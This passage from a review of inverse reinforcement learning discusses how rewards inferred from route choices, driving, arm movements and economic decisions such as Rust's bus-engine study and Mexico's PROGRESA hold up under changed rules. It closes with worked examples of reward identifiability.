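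Local preferences are a reasonable explanation, but the same drop could occur if drivers everywhere wanted the same things. A road with a given speed limit and surface may be wide and quiet in one country and full of market stalls in another. If the features don't record the stalls, the weight on the speed limit will include their effect and be wrong for roads without them. Tran and colleagues point out that a reward transfers only if it captures a stable preference, and that a reward may instead reflect the opportunities in one city, its congestion, the platform that selected the routes or sensor errors.

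This weakens the case for inferring a reward at all. That case assumed the commuter would value a minute of travel time the same after moving to another city. She may well do so, but the Google Maps study gives no direct evidence of it, because it compared regions and did not follow drivers who moved between them.

Later research has not settled whether fitted rewards transfer to new settings. Tran and colleagues, whose search ran to August 2026, cite Zhao and Liang's study of Shanghai taxis, in which a fitted reward predicted routes to destinations left out of the training data. They note that this doesn't show the reward would hold in other cities or under other policies. Across the work they reviewed, they found limited evidence on transfer between road networks and on responses to real interventions such as tolls and closures. They class the Google Maps study as emerging evidence because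 they treat it as a preprint and because outsiders can't check an evaluation on private data. The second reason is sound, but the study had already appeared at a major machine learning conference in 2024.

*A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) makes a related criticism of machine learning methods for route choice. Most produce route probabilities, policies or hidden rewards, and do not try to recover the costs a driver perceives on each link.

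### What a known destination contributes

Every trip used to fit these rewards came with a destination. This removed a large part of the problem, because the researchers had to infer only the driver's preferences about how to get there, not her goal. In the model, the trip ends at the destination and no further penalties arise. The researchers assume that changing the destination changes nothing else about the reward, so trips to thousands of different places all provide evidence about the same weights.

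In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues compared IRL with tallies of past turns by predicting 55,725 turns at junctions. A tally that ignored the destination was right 85.8% of the time. When they divided the map into four million cells and kept a separate tally for each destination cell, accuracy fell to 59.3%, because the data held too few earlier trips from the same junction to the same cell. Their IRL model used the exact destination and was right 91.0% of the time, or 93.2% with traffic reports and the time of day.

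The saving is even larger on Google's network. A policy written out in full would need a separate set of choices for each of 200 million destinations, while a reward needs only one number per link. Google can compute and store those numbers in advance, then run a fast route search whenever someone asks for directions.

The same model did much worse when it wasn't given the destination. Ziebart and colleagues tried to infer where a taxi was going from the part of the trip it had already made. After 10% of the trip, the model's estimate was on average 6.7 km from the true destination, and after 90% it was still 3.3 km away. Taxi drivers are harder to predict than most people, though, because they visit a much wider range of places.

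A reward fitted to routes with a known destination also can't show whether the driver wanted to go there. All the routes being compared end in the same place, so the value of arriving cancels out.

That question arises again when researchers model a whole day. Tran and colleagues give the example of a parent who has to drop a child at school by a fixed time, get to work and perhaps buy groceries before going home. She chooses where to go, when to leave and how long to stay, as well as which routes to take. If she stays at home, an observer may infer that she likes being there, when she actually has no childcare or no way to travel. Researchers have applied IRL to phone records and travel surveys and used the results to generate daily schedules. Tran and colleagues consider this evidence more limited than the evidence on routes, and think it does not yet establish that the fitted rewards would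 stay the same after a major change in a person's household or in the places they can reach.

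## Driving, walking and other skilled movement

Drivers can choose a route before they set off, but braking behind a taxi or stepping into a gap in traffic takes a second or two and involves little deliberation. Still, people have practised these skills thousands of times, so their actions may be close to the best way of getting what they want. Researchers have applied IRL to skilled movement in simulators, on real roads and in studies of how people move their arms.

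### Driving in Las Vegas

Much of the early work on driving used simulators. Abbeel and Ng's method could imitate different driving styles from different demonstrations, according to the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018). In *Learning to Drive using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Deep Q-Networks* (2016), Sharifzadeh, Chiotellis and colleagues trained a simulated car that soon avoided collisions and changed lanes much as people do. Both teams tested their methods in simulation, so neither result is strong evidence about real traffic. In 2021, Huang, Wu and Lv fitted a handful of weights to recorded highway driving, but they did not test the result on a real car.

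Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did. Their system, DriveIRL, learned from about 556 hours of skilled human driving in Las Vegas. It chooses how to drive in three steps:

1. Generate candidate trajectories along the planned route, usually 50 to 150 of them, ranging from hard braking to moderate acceleration.
2. Discard any candidate that fails a safety check. To pass, the car must be able to follow the candidate for one second, then brake firmly, and stay at least 1.5 metres from the vehicle ahead even if that vehicle brakes hard.
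3. Score the remaining candidates with the learned reward and follow the best one.

Phan-Minh and colleagues used a neural network as the reward. Its inputs include the time to a collision, the gap to the car ahead, the speed limit and how abruptly the car would speed up or slow down. They fitted the network by maximum entropy, with softmax choice over whole trajectories. There are only about 100 candidate trajectories, so a computer can add up the terms in the softmax formula directly, without the backward and forward passes that a road network requires.

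The researchers first tested DriveIRL in simulation, on 3,000 ten-second scenes that they had kept out of training. The other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. Without the safety check, DriveIRL's collision rate was 0.003, compared with 0.005 for a standard car-following formula and 0.161 for a car that held a constant speed. DriveIRL also stayed about twice as close to the human driver's trajectory as the formula did. However, the recorded vehicles could not react to DriveIRL, so a car behind might run into it simply because DriveIRL was going more slowly than the human had.

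The second test was a road trial on the Las Vegas Strip, with a trained operator ready to take over. Without the safety check, the car drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route. The operator took over in areas where the trial required it, and twice because the car behaved badly. With the check, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only in areas where the trial required it.

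These trials show that a reward learned from people can produce reasonable speeds and gaps in heavy traffic, although they were far too short to measure how often the car would crash. The reward's role was also limited, because hand-written rules supplied the route and the candidates, and Phan-Minh and colleagues removed lane changes from the data since they mainly wanted the car to learn to follow the traffic ahead.

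They also did not treat everything the human driver did as a sign of what to aim for. To fit the reward, they represented each human trajectory by the nearest candidate that passed the safety check. When they allowed possibly unsafe candidates as well, the collision rate in a smaller set of simulated runs rose from 0.001 to 0.036. The check is cautious, so the driver may have had good reasons for some of the moves it excluded. But DriveIRL's good record depends partly on the researchers' own judgement of how a car should behave.

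### Crossing and overtaking in a simulator

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied two simulated tasks with more varied choices. In the first, 52 people used a keyboard to move a figure across several roads within 30 seconds. They earned points for moving forward and finishing early, and lost 100 to 1,000 points if a car hit the figure. In the second, which came from an earlier study by Lee and colleagues, 47 people drove along a three-lane highway and tried to overtake 35 other cars. They earned points at a rate that rose with the square of their speed, and lost 200 points for a crash.

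Standard IRL assumes that people take the whole future into account. The Google Maps algorithm shortened that horizon to ten steps everywhere. Kim and colleagues let foresight vary with the situation, since someone may look further ahead on an empty pavement than in front of a car.

Kim and colleagues used adversarial IRL to train one reward for each participant and four policies that all use it. Each policy adds up the reward over a different number of steps, from 2 to 10 on the crossing and from 12 to 24 (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) on the highway, and uses a learned estimate for the reward after that. With the reward and policies fixed, they trained another small network, the *router*, to set how much weight each policy gets in each situation. They call the method SC-AIRL.

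The number of steps is only a rough measure of how far ahead someone looks, so Kim and colleagues describe the inferred depth as a proxy for foresight. If the learned estimates were perfect, all four policies would value actions the same way, however many steps they added up explicitly.

Their main test was to predict held-out actions, using 8 of the 40 crossing maps and 4 of the 22 highway scenarios. These are the shares of actions that each model predicted correctly:

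| Model | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One of the four policies alone | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Four policies, weights fixed for each round | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Four policies, weights varying with the situation (SC-AIRL) | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Plain imitation, with no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

SC-AIRL improved on the standard method by 9.8 percentage points on the crossing and 8.9 on the highway. Only part of this improvement came from letting foresight vary with the situation. The fairest comparison is with the model that has the same four policies but keeps their weights fixed for each round, and SC-AIRL improved on that model by 3.0 and 4.3 points.

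Plain imitation did better than every model that learned a reward. On the highway, people left the controls alone in 79.4% of the held-out steps, so always guessing "no action" would have matched imitation and beaten SC-AIRL. Imitation also did better than SC-AIRL on the average log-probability of the highway actions (−0.62 against −1.51), which takes account of how much probability a model gives to rarer actions.

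Learning a reward helped more in simulated runs, where a model's earlier actions affect the situations it faces later. On the highway, imitation's crash rate differed from the participant's by 26 percentage points on average. The difference was 17 points for SC-AIRL and 16 for standard adversarial IRL, so varying the foresight did not help with crashes. On the crossing, SC-AIRL's success rate differed from the participant's by 18 points and imitation's by 19. Even a perfect model would have differed by about 12 points, because there were only eight held-out rounds per person. Kim and colleagues therefore don't rank the models on that measure.

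### Prediction without recovery

Unusually, both tasks had a stated score, so Kim and colleagues could have checked whether the learned highway reward rises with the square of speed, or whether the learned crossing reward makes a red car (1,000 points) ten times worse than a green one (100 points). They did not compare the learned rewards with the scores. They say they don't regard a learned reward as the participant's true one, and they don't apply it to settings with different dynamics.

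The comparison would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the policies received part of the score as reward during training. On the crossing, they received extra reward for getting across and a penalty for being hit, and on the highway they lost 50 points for a crash. These penalties already discouraged crashes, so the learned reward did not have to account for all of a participant's wish to avoid them. The participants may also have cared about things other than the score. The crossing task paid a bonus of at most about $3.60, and some people may have enjoyed taking risks.

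Kim and colleagues instead compared the learned rewards with one another. For each participant, they calculated how closely two rewards agreed across the available actions in the recorded situations. The average correlations were:

| Rewards compared | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| SC-AIRL and standard adversarial IRL | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| SC-AIRL, two training runs | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Standard adversarial IRL, two training runs | 0.85 | 0.83 |

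When the researchers trained SC-AIRL twice on the same person's crossings, the two rewards had a correlation of 0.80, so more than a third of the variation in one had no linear relation to the other. Using a different method increased the disagreement only slightly.

This is reasonable evidence of consistency, but not of either reward being correct, because the methods used the same demonstrations, the same kind of reward network and the same extra rewards for the policies, and so could share an error. A low correlation doesn't prove that a reward is wrong either, because quite different rewards can imply the same behaviour.

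The accuracy figures show even more clearly that a model can predict behaviour better without learning more about what people want. The three models with one or four policies all use the same learned reward for a given participant and training run. Their accuracy ranges from 61.0% to 64.7% on the crossing and from 65.4% to 71.8% on the highway, and all of that improvement comes from how the models combine the policies.

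Kim and colleagues used fitted models to generate artificial behaviour, trained new routers on it, and checked whether these reproduced the original depths of foresight. On the crossing, the new routers ranked participants in nearly the same order as the original routers by how much their foresight changed near a car (a correlation of 0.90). The test kept the policies fixed and assumed that the model was right, so it shows only that the router can recover depths from behaviour the model produced.

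In the highway task, people whose estimated foresight changed more near another car also reported more impulsive behaviour on an independent questionnaire, with a correlation of 0.42 after adjusting for task score. This is some evidence that the model measures something real about people. But estimates of that change correlated at only about 0.2 to 0.3 between training runs, so the link needs replication.

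### Reaching and handling objects

Research on bodily movement often uses an older name for the method, inverse optimal control, and infers a cost to minimise rather than a reward to maximise. Suppose a woman's hand is 10 cm from a cup and her first movement covers u cm. She dislikes both the distance left over and the effort of moving, so her cost is

q × (10 − u)² + c × u²

where q is the weight on accuracy and c is the weight on effort. The best first movement covers a fraction q/(q + c) of the distance. If she moves 8 cm, then q must be four times c. Studies of real arms use more terms and whole trajectories, but the principle is the same. They look for weights under which no small permitted change to the recorded movement would lower the cost.

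The inferred weights depend on which movements are permitted. Suppose a stiff shoulder stops her after 6 cm. An observer who doesn't know this would infer that q is only 1.5 times c, and think she minds effort more than she does. *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task* (2018) addresses this by inferring the limits on movement along with the weights. In its experiment, three people each handled one end of an object while a robot repeatedly changed its position. A model with squared costs and limits on shoulder movement predicted their arm movements well. The fitted models differed from person to person, although three people are too few to show how much such costs vary in general.

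*Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for a single cost function that fits everyone's reaching. The inferred cost penalises acceleration and rapid changes in joint torque (turning force), and the weights on its terms change as the hand moves. Across all participants and postures, it reconstructed recorded movements markedly more accurately than costs with fixed weights. The paper presents this as the first evidence that people may change the balance between effort, smoothness and accuracy during a reach.

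People may change the weights during a movement, but a better reconstruction is weak evidence that they do. Fixed weights are a special case of changing ones, so changing weights can always fit recorded movements at least as well. They might also make up for something missing from the cost function. If people slow down near a cup because they can't see its handle clearly, a model without vision could reproduce this by raising the weight on smoothness at the end of the reach. The fact that one pattern of weights worked for different people and postures is stronger evidence, because a pattern that only fitted one person's quirks would probably have failed on the others.

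The two studies of arm movement are compatible, because people could share a broad pattern and still differ in how much they mind effort. Neither study tested the preferences it inferred against known ones. It is hard to see how anyone could do so directly, since people can't say how much they dislike a change in torque at the elbow in the way they can say whether they would pay a $2 toll.

### Practice and fast feedback

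Inferring people's aims from their behaviour is easier when they are good at getting what they want, and practice and fast feedback should make them good at skilled movement. A driver who brakes too late at a red light feels the jolt within a second and will probably meet another red light a few minutes later. Over the years she can settle on a comfortable way of braking without calculating anything. Her remaining errors should be small, and she should brake slightly too early about as often as slightly too late. Softmax choice then describes her behaviour fairly well.

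A 2023 study by Van Opheusden and colleagues, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that people plan further ahead in a game as they gain expertise. If the same is true of driving, the long planning horizon of standard IRL should suit experienced drivers better than beginners.

An hour in a simulator provides much less practice than years on the road. Participants in the crossing task practised for five minutes and then played for 40 minutes, with most completing about 100 rounds or more. Cars still hit them in 45% of the held-out rounds. On the highway, 72% of all rounds ended in a crash.

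The highway scoring made crashing less foolish than these figures suggest. A driver at top speed earned 144 points a second, enough to make up the 200-point crash penalty in less than a second and a half. A crash also ended the round, but speed could still be worth the risk. Thirty seconds at top speed followed by a crash would earn 4,120 points, while a full minute at half that speed would earn 2,160 (leaving out the bonus for overtaking everyone). Recklessness was harder to justify on the crossing, where the worst collision carried the same penalty as finishing 20 seconds later.

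Simulated runs of the crossing give better evidence that people planned less well than standard IRL assumes. The participants got across in 52% of the held-out rounds, while policies fitted to them by standard adversarial IRL got across in 79%. Policies fitted by SC-AIRL, which allows for limited and varying foresight, came closer, at 60%. This is what one would expect if people wanted to get across but did not plan far enough ahead. Kim and colleagues gave the policies extra reward for getting across, which may also explain part of the difference.

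Fast feedback improves only the parts of a skill that it covers. A driver learns on every trip whether her braking is comfortable, but she could follow other cars too closely for years without an accident. She may get home slightly sooner, which encourages the habit. An observer who assumes that she is close to optimal will infer that she knowingly accepted the danger, when she may have underestimated it. With DriveIRL, Phan-Minh and colleagues reduced this problem by ruling out risky trajectories before they fitted the reward, so the car did not have to learn the value of safety from drivers who rarely experience a crash.

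## Economic models tested under changed rules

Most of the tests on routes and skilled movement used held-out behaviour under unchanged rules. Plain imitation can do well on such tests without modelling what people want, as it did on the simulated crossing and highway. Predicting behaviour under new rules is harder because the old data contain no examples of it.

A person's policy depends on what she wants and what her actions lead to. When a new rule changes what her actions lead to, a copy of her old policy is out of date, but an observer who knows her reward and the new dynamics can compute a new policy. Robert Lucas made this kind of argument about economic policy in 1976.

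Fitting a reward doesn't guarantee a good forecast, though, because the reward may partly reflect the old dynamics. Rawat and Rust cite an experiment in which Fu, Luo and Levine trained a simulated four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. The robot failed completely with adversarial imitation, but it learned to crawl with a reward from adversarial IRL, which tries to separate the reward from the dynamics.

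Companies and governments change the rules for people too. Coursera, which offers online courses, used to release course material in sequence, then switched to releasing it all at once. *Binge Consumption of Online Content* (2017) models how students choose among courses, lectures, quizzes and breaks, simulates how the timing of release affects bingeing and learning, and tests the predictions on data from after the switch. Counts of earlier behaviour would poorly predict how many lectures students watch in a row once they no longer have to wait. The switch is a weaker test than a randomised experiment because the students who enrolled afterwards may have differed from the earlier ones.

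Economists make most of these forecasts with dynamic discrete choice models, whose standard form Kang proves equivalent to maximum entropy IRL.

### Zurcher's bus engines

For his study of Harold Zurcher, Rust had monthly odometer readings and repair records from December 1974 to May 1985, and he fitted his main model to 104 buses. Each month, Zurcher either kept a bus's engine or replaced it with a rebuilt one. The situation in the model is the mileage since the last replacement, which Rust divided into 90 steps of 5,000 miles. If Zurcher keeps the engine, the mileage rises by zero, one or two steps over the month. If he replaces it, the count starts again from zero. In the simplest version, the rewards are

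reward of keeping = −c × (number of steps)

reward of replacing = −R

where R is the cost of a replacement and c is the amount by which monthly running costs rise with every 5,000 miles. Running costs cover maintenance, fuel, insurance and the goodwill lost in breakdowns. Rust had no separate data on these, so he could estimate only how their total rises with mileage.

Mileage alone could not explain when Zurcher replaced engines, since he replaced one after 82,400 miles and another after 387,300. Rust's model accounts for the variation with taste shocks, which stand for things that Zurcher knew and Rust didn't, such as a driver's report that the bus was running smoothly or a shortage of free service bays.

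For the 37 buses bought in 1975, the fitted values are 10.08 for R and 0.0023 for c. These numbers have no units, so the observer needs outside information to convert them to dollars. Zurcher told Rust that replacing one of these engines cost $7,513 in parts and labour, so a unit of reward is worth about $746, and monthly running costs rise by $1.70 for every 5,000 miles. An engine with 300,000 miles on it costs about $100 a month more to run than a new one.

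For the newer buses, the corresponding rise is $3.75. This steeper rise would explain why Zurcher replaced engines in buses bought in 1979 about 57,600 miles earlier on average than in the 1975 buses, even though each replacement cost about a quarter more. But Rust inferred the rise from Zurcher's replacement decisions, so it is hardly independent evidence for the explanation. Repair bills could have provided independent evidence.

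### How far ahead Zurcher looked

The figure of $1.70 also depends on the discount factor. Rust could not estimate it precisely, because a lower discount factor and a higher replacement cost both make the model's Zurcher put off replacing engines. He therefore fixed it at 0.9999 a month, which gives a cost a year away almost its full weight, and compared the result with a discount factor of 0, which describes a manager who considers only the current month. Converting both versions to dollars with the same $7,513 gives these results for the 1975 buses:

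| | Looks ahead (0.9999) | This month only (0) |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in monthly running costs per 5,000 miles | $1.70 | about $70 |
| Extra monthly cost at 300,000 miles | about $100 | about $4,200 |
| Chance of replacement each month at 450,000 miles | about 7% | over 20% |
| Log-likelihood (higher is better) | −3,304.2 | −3,306.0 |

The two versions imply running costs that differ by a factor of about 40, yet they fit the record almost equally well. The difference in fit has a p-value of 0.053 for these buses and 0.029 for the newer ones. When Rust let running costs follow a more flexible curve, the difference nearly disappeared. Ferrall later corrected discrepancies in how Rust and later researchers had processed the data (*Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, 2023). The estimates changed modestly, and the p-values stayed essentially the same.

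The better reason to reject the short-sighted version is that it can explain why Zurcher replaced engines at all only if old ones were extremely expensive to run. A manager who thinks only about this month has little reason to buy an engine unless it saves him roughly its own price within the month. Rust thought running costs that high were implausible, and Zurcher told him that maintenance costs rise very slowly with mileage.

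Rust also showed Zurcher several curves for the chance of replacing an engine at each mileage and asked which best described what he did. Zurcher chose the ones that level off at 7% or 8% a month after 350,000 miles. There were too few observations beyond 300,000 miles to determine which curves were right. Other cost curves fitted the data about as well but implied that the chance of replacement rose sharply or even fell. Zurcher's answer is useful evidence, but Rust used it to choose between models, so it can't also serve as an independent test of the model he chose.

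### Engines at other prices

With the fitted costs, Rust could calculate how many engines Zurcher would replace each year if the parts cost more or less than the actual $4,343. Engine prices had varied little, so he could not estimate this by comparing years when engines were cheap with years when they were expensive.

At an engine price of $4,343, the forward-looking and short-sighted versions of the model predict the same number of replacements, because the fitting procedure makes both match the record at that price. At other prices their predictions differ, and the short-sighted version responds much more strongly. If engines become permanently cheaper, a manager who looks ahead sees that a replacement will cost less next year as well as now, so waiting also becomes more attractive. A short-sighted manager considers only the lower price now and buys more engines.

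Rust did not test the forecast against a real change in price. At most, he compared the long-run average mileage at replacement that he computed, about 288,000 miles, with the recorded average of 257,000 for the 1975 buses. He considered these close because they differ by less than half the standard deviation between engines. That is a generous standard for an average over 33 replacements, although the recorded average is somewhat low because it omits five engines still running after more than 310,000 miles.

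The forecast also assumes that Zurcher can't change each bus's monthly mileage, but Rust noticed that the company moved older buses to charter work and quieter routes. If engines became very expensive, Zurcher could run the old buses less instead of replacing their engines on the same schedule. A model that is adequate at the usual price could therefore predict wrongly at a new one, even if it had his costs exactly right.

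### A school subsidy in Mexico

The Mexican government's PROGRESA programme paid poor rural families on condition that their children attended school. The government introduced it first in randomly chosen villages, so researchers could compare similar families with and without the payments. Todd and Wolpin (2006) fitted a model of parents' decisions using only families who did not receive the payments, used it to predict the payments' effect, and compared the prediction with the effect measured in the experiment.

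Researchers can infer the effect of a school subsidy from families who never received one. Suppose a 13-year-old girl can go to school or earn 500 pesos a month. Sending her to school costs her family 500 pesos in lost wages, or 350 with a subsidy of 150. The data may already include families whose daughters could earn only 350 pesos, and their decisions suggest what the first family would do with the subsidy.

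The match is imperfect because the subsidised family is 150 pesos richer than the low-wage family whichever option it chooses. The model therefore has to allow for the effect of income on schooling. It also has to assume that parents treat a peso from the government like a peso of wages. If they saw the payment as a sign that officials thought school was important, the real effect could be larger than the forecast.

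Rawat and Rust write that the model accurately predicted how the subsidised group's behaviour changed. This is much stronger evidence than a good fit. The model could not have memorised responses to a subsidy that nobody in its data received, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups had different preferences to begin with. However, they report neither the predicted effect nor the measured one. A forecast can be right on average but too high for younger children and too low for older ones, so their statement alone doesn't show how well the model captured different families' preferences.

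### Paying for the next chapter

Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), in *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, extend adversarial IRL to stories that readers buy or unlock in instalments. After each episode, a reader either leaves or continues, which may mean paying or waiting. The model treats the text of the episodes as part of the situation, so the reward can depend on what happens in the story. It also allows readers to have different tastes.

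In this model, leaving is worth zero and ends the reader's involvement with the story. Economists call this kind of option an anchor action. It lets the observer separate a reader's enjoyment of the current chapter from her interest in later chapters.

Suppose a story has two chapters left and a reader can leave before either one. Leaving is worth 0, so with no discounting and σ set to 1, the log-odds of reading a chapter equal the value of reading it. If half the readers who reach the last chapter read it, reading it is worth 0. If 73% of readers read the chapter before it, reading that chapter is worth 1, but this includes the value of reaching the last chapter. Under the soft Bellman equation, that value is log 2, or 0.69, so the earlier chapter itself contributes only 0.31.

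Now suppose the platform charges for the last chapter, and the price lowers the reward of reading it by 1. The share who read it falls from 50% to 27%. Reaching it is worth 0.31 instead of 0.69, so the value of reading the earlier chapter falls from 1 to 0.62, and its readership from 73% to 65%. The earlier chapter loses readers even though it costs the same as before, provided that readers know about the charge in advance. An observer who only copied the old behaviour would still predict 73% for the earlier chapter.

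The calculation would change if leaving had a different value. A reader who has another story waiting on her phone may stop reading sooner, and an observer who didn't know about that story would conclude that she disliked the chapter.

Lee, Sudhir and Wang used their fitted rewards to simulate new pricing policies. In the simulations, letting readers wait for free access could help those with a high willingness to pay get through weaker episodes, after which they bought more. The platform also earned more by charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free.

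The model also has some experimental support. Rawat and Rust report that Lee, Sudhir and Wang, like Todd and Wolpin, fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. Rawat and Rust don't say what the experiment on readers changed. The result is evidence that the model can forecast responses to at least one intervention, but it doesn't show that anyone has tried the recommended pattern of paywalls on real readers.

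### Lower car taxes in Denmark

The Danish forecasts have less support, because Gillingham and colleagues, including Rust, only simulated the lower car taxes. They also had to predict how the whole car market would respond, not just how one person would respond to a price. When new cars become cheaper, people will pay less for used ones, which affects what current owners can get for their cars and whether they want to trade them in. The researchers accounted for this by computing a new equilibrium for the whole market, but an error about buyers' preferences could then spread to the predicted used-car prices, tax revenue and emissions.

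Rawat and Rust compare such simulations to crash tests, since they let a government try out a policy cheaply before adopting it. The comparison is fair only if the simulated people respond to the policy as real people would. Economists could check this against an actual change in the tax, much as engineers check simulated crashes by crashing some real cars.

Even a real tax cut would test only some of the conclusions. Statisticians could measure car sales, tax receipts and emissions, but they could not measure the claimed improvement in most people's welfare in the same way, because that claim assumes that the inferred preferences reflect what is good for buyers. If many Danes underestimate how much they will spend on petrol, a model could forecast their purchases perfectly and still exaggerate how much they gain from buying more cars.

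### What a correct forecast supports

Rawat and Rust say these models can forecast accurately when their identifying assumptions, which select one reward from the many that fit the observed behaviour, are at least approximately correct. They also say these assumptions are hard to verify. A successful forecast under a new rule is valuable partly because it is one of the few external checks on them.

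A forecast of behaviour under a changed rule tests only the assumptions that matter for that change. The PROGRESA subsidy changed how much money families gave up by sending a child to school, so the successful forecast supports the model's account of how parents weigh money against schooling. It is much weaker evidence about how they would respond to a better teacher or a safer road to school. An observer could be wrong about both responses and still predict the subsidy's effect, because neither teachers nor roads changed. Some forecasts are the same for every reward that fits the data, so their success can't show which of those rewards is right.

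There is also too little evidence to say how often such forecasts succeed. Rawat and Rust cite two experimental successes in economics and no failures, but researchers are probably more eager to publish a model that passed a test than one that failed. Still, the successes are evidence that inferring preferences can help predict behaviour under new rules, not just reproduce past behaviour. They are most convincing where a new rule changes the cost of a familiar choice and people's earlier decisions show how they respond to that kind of cost.

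## How much of the reward behaviour pins down

Even a perfect record of someone's choices leaves part of her reward undetermined. This matters little for predicting what she will do under the same rules, but it can lead to the opposite prediction when the rules change. Researchers call a reward function *identifiable* if unlimited data on behaviour would single it out.

To isolate the problem, suppose that people follow softmax choice exactly, with σ = 1. Suppose too that the observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the probability of every action in every situation. (If the observer doesn't know how rational people are, the ambiguity is worse.)

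### Rewards that fit equally well

The log-odds show how much better one action is than another in the same situation, but not how good either is. They also don't separate an action's immediate reward from the value of what it leads to.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show how much of the reward a policy leaves undetermined. With 1,000 situations and three actions in each, a reward function contains 3,000 numbers. The policy gives a probability for each action, but the three probabilities in each situation must add up to one, so it supplies only 2,000 independent numbers. The remaining 1,000 are free, one for each situation. Cao and colleagues prove that whatever values the observer assigns to the situations, exactly one reward fits both those values and the policy.

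Another way to describe this freedom is to pick any number h(s) for each situation, called a *potential*, and add

β Σ p(s′|s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

to the reward of each action. This is *reward shaping*. The person loses h(s) on acting in one situation and gains the discounted potential of the next, which she loses again when she acts there. The net effect is to lower the value of every action in situation s by the same amount, h(s). The differences between actions stay the same, and so does the policy. According to Kang, Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that this is essentially the only ambiguity. If two rewards imply the same policy under the same dynamics and discount factor, they differ by a potential.

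Rawat and Rust point out that the logarithm of the policy is a reward that fits behaviour perfectly. Computing it requires no knowledge of the dynamics. For the commuter who takes the motorway on 80% of mornings, it gives −0.22 to the motorway and −1.61 to the river road, and softmax turns these numbers back into 80% and 20%. Under this reward every situation is worth zero, so she would have no reason to think ahead. She would go on taking the motorway on 80% of mornings even if it now led to a different city. The logarithm of the policy is imitation in the form of a reward, so its perfect fit is no evidence about what she wants.

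People who never make a mistake reveal even less. If a driver always takes a road with a reward of −4 over one with a lower reward, the other road's reward could be −5 or −500. A softmax driver would take the better road 73% of the time if the other's reward were −5, and practically always if it were −500. Some randomness in behaviour is therefore useful, provided the observer knows its form.

### A diversion that reverses the forecast

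Suppose a driver at junction S can take the north road to A, for a reward of −1, or the south road to B, for a reward of −3. Driving on to her goal adds −3 from A or −2 from B. Without discounting, her total reward is −4 by the north road and −5 by the south road. If she chooses each route with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, she takes the north road 73% of the time.

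Now set the potential of A to −5 and leave the others at zero. This gives a second reward:

| Stretch of road | True reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| North road, S to A | −1 | −6 |
| A to the goal | −3 | +2 |
| South road, S to B | −3 | −3 |
| B to the goal | −2 | −2 |

The northern route still totals −4 and the southern route −5, so both rewards predict the same 73%. Taken literally, the altered reward describes someone who hates the north road and enjoys the stretch after A. Watching her at A can't refute this, because only one road leads onward from there.

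Then roadworks divert the north road to B, but the reward for driving it stays the same. Under the true reward, the northern route now totals −3 and the southern route −5, so 88% of drivers should go north. Under the altered reward, the northern route totals −8, so only 5% should.

The altered reward fails because it attaches the penalty of 5 for reaching A to the north road, so the penalty stays even when the road no longer leads to A. If the observer had stored the potential separately and recalculated the penalty from where each road leads, the northern route would total −3 and the forecast would be correct.

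### Forecasts that do not need the full reward

Many changes cause fewer problems for prediction than the diversion does. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues showed in 2021 that some counterfactual predictions are the same for every reward that fits the observed behaviour. Rawat and Rust quote the 2021 work's conclusion as a "call for caution while leaving room for optimism".

The two-road example shows why a toll is one of the safe cases. With a toll of 2 on the north road, the northern route totals −6 under either reward, and both predict that 27% will take it. The forecast works because the toll adds a known amount to one action and doesn't change where any road goes. Closing a road is also safe, because a potential changes the total of every remaining route from S to the goal by the same amount and so leaves their ranking unchanged.

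The true and altered rewards can give different predictions when the reward for one action changes by a percentage. Suppose resurfacing halves the penalty for taking the north road. The true reward for that road rises from −1 to −0.5, while the altered one rises from −6 to −3. The true reward predicts that 82% will now go north, and the altered one predicts 98%.

The school subsidy in Mexico was closer to a toll than to a diversion, because it added a known number of pesos to the payoff from attending school. The effect of a reform that gave school leavers better jobs would be harder to forecast, because the reform would change what schooling leads to. An observer who thought students attended because they loved school, when they were actually hoping for a good job, could predict the effect of the subsidy correctly and still be wrong about the reform.

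### An action of known value

Economists usually fill in the missing numbers by assuming that every situation has an anchor action, whose reward they already know. In the two-road example, suppose the observer already knows the costs of both stretches of the southern route, and that drivers at A can also take a ferry straight to the goal, at a known cost of 4. The observer can then work out the rest in three steps:

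1. At A, 73% of drivers stay on the road, so the log-odds are 1. The road must be better than the ferry by 1, which makes its reward −3.
2. The value of being at A is the soft value of the two options, log(exp(−3) + exp(−4)), or about −2.69.
3. At S, 79% now go north, because the ferry has made A slightly more attractive. The log-odds are 1.31, so going north is worth 1.31 more than the southern route's −5, or −3.69. Subtracting the value of being at A leaves −1 for the north road itself.

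The result depends on the anchor. If the observer wrongly thinks drivers enjoy the ferry and gives it a reward of +1, the same percentages and steps yield +2 for the stretch after A and −6 for the north road. This is the altered reward again, and it fits as well as before.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation, since it doesn't restrict which behaviour the model can describe. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both are right, because a wrong anchor can still fit behaviour under the old dynamics but give wrong forecasts under new ones. As Kang and colleagues note, the optimal policy is the same whatever value the observer gives the anchor, so data from one set of dynamics can't show that the value is wrong.

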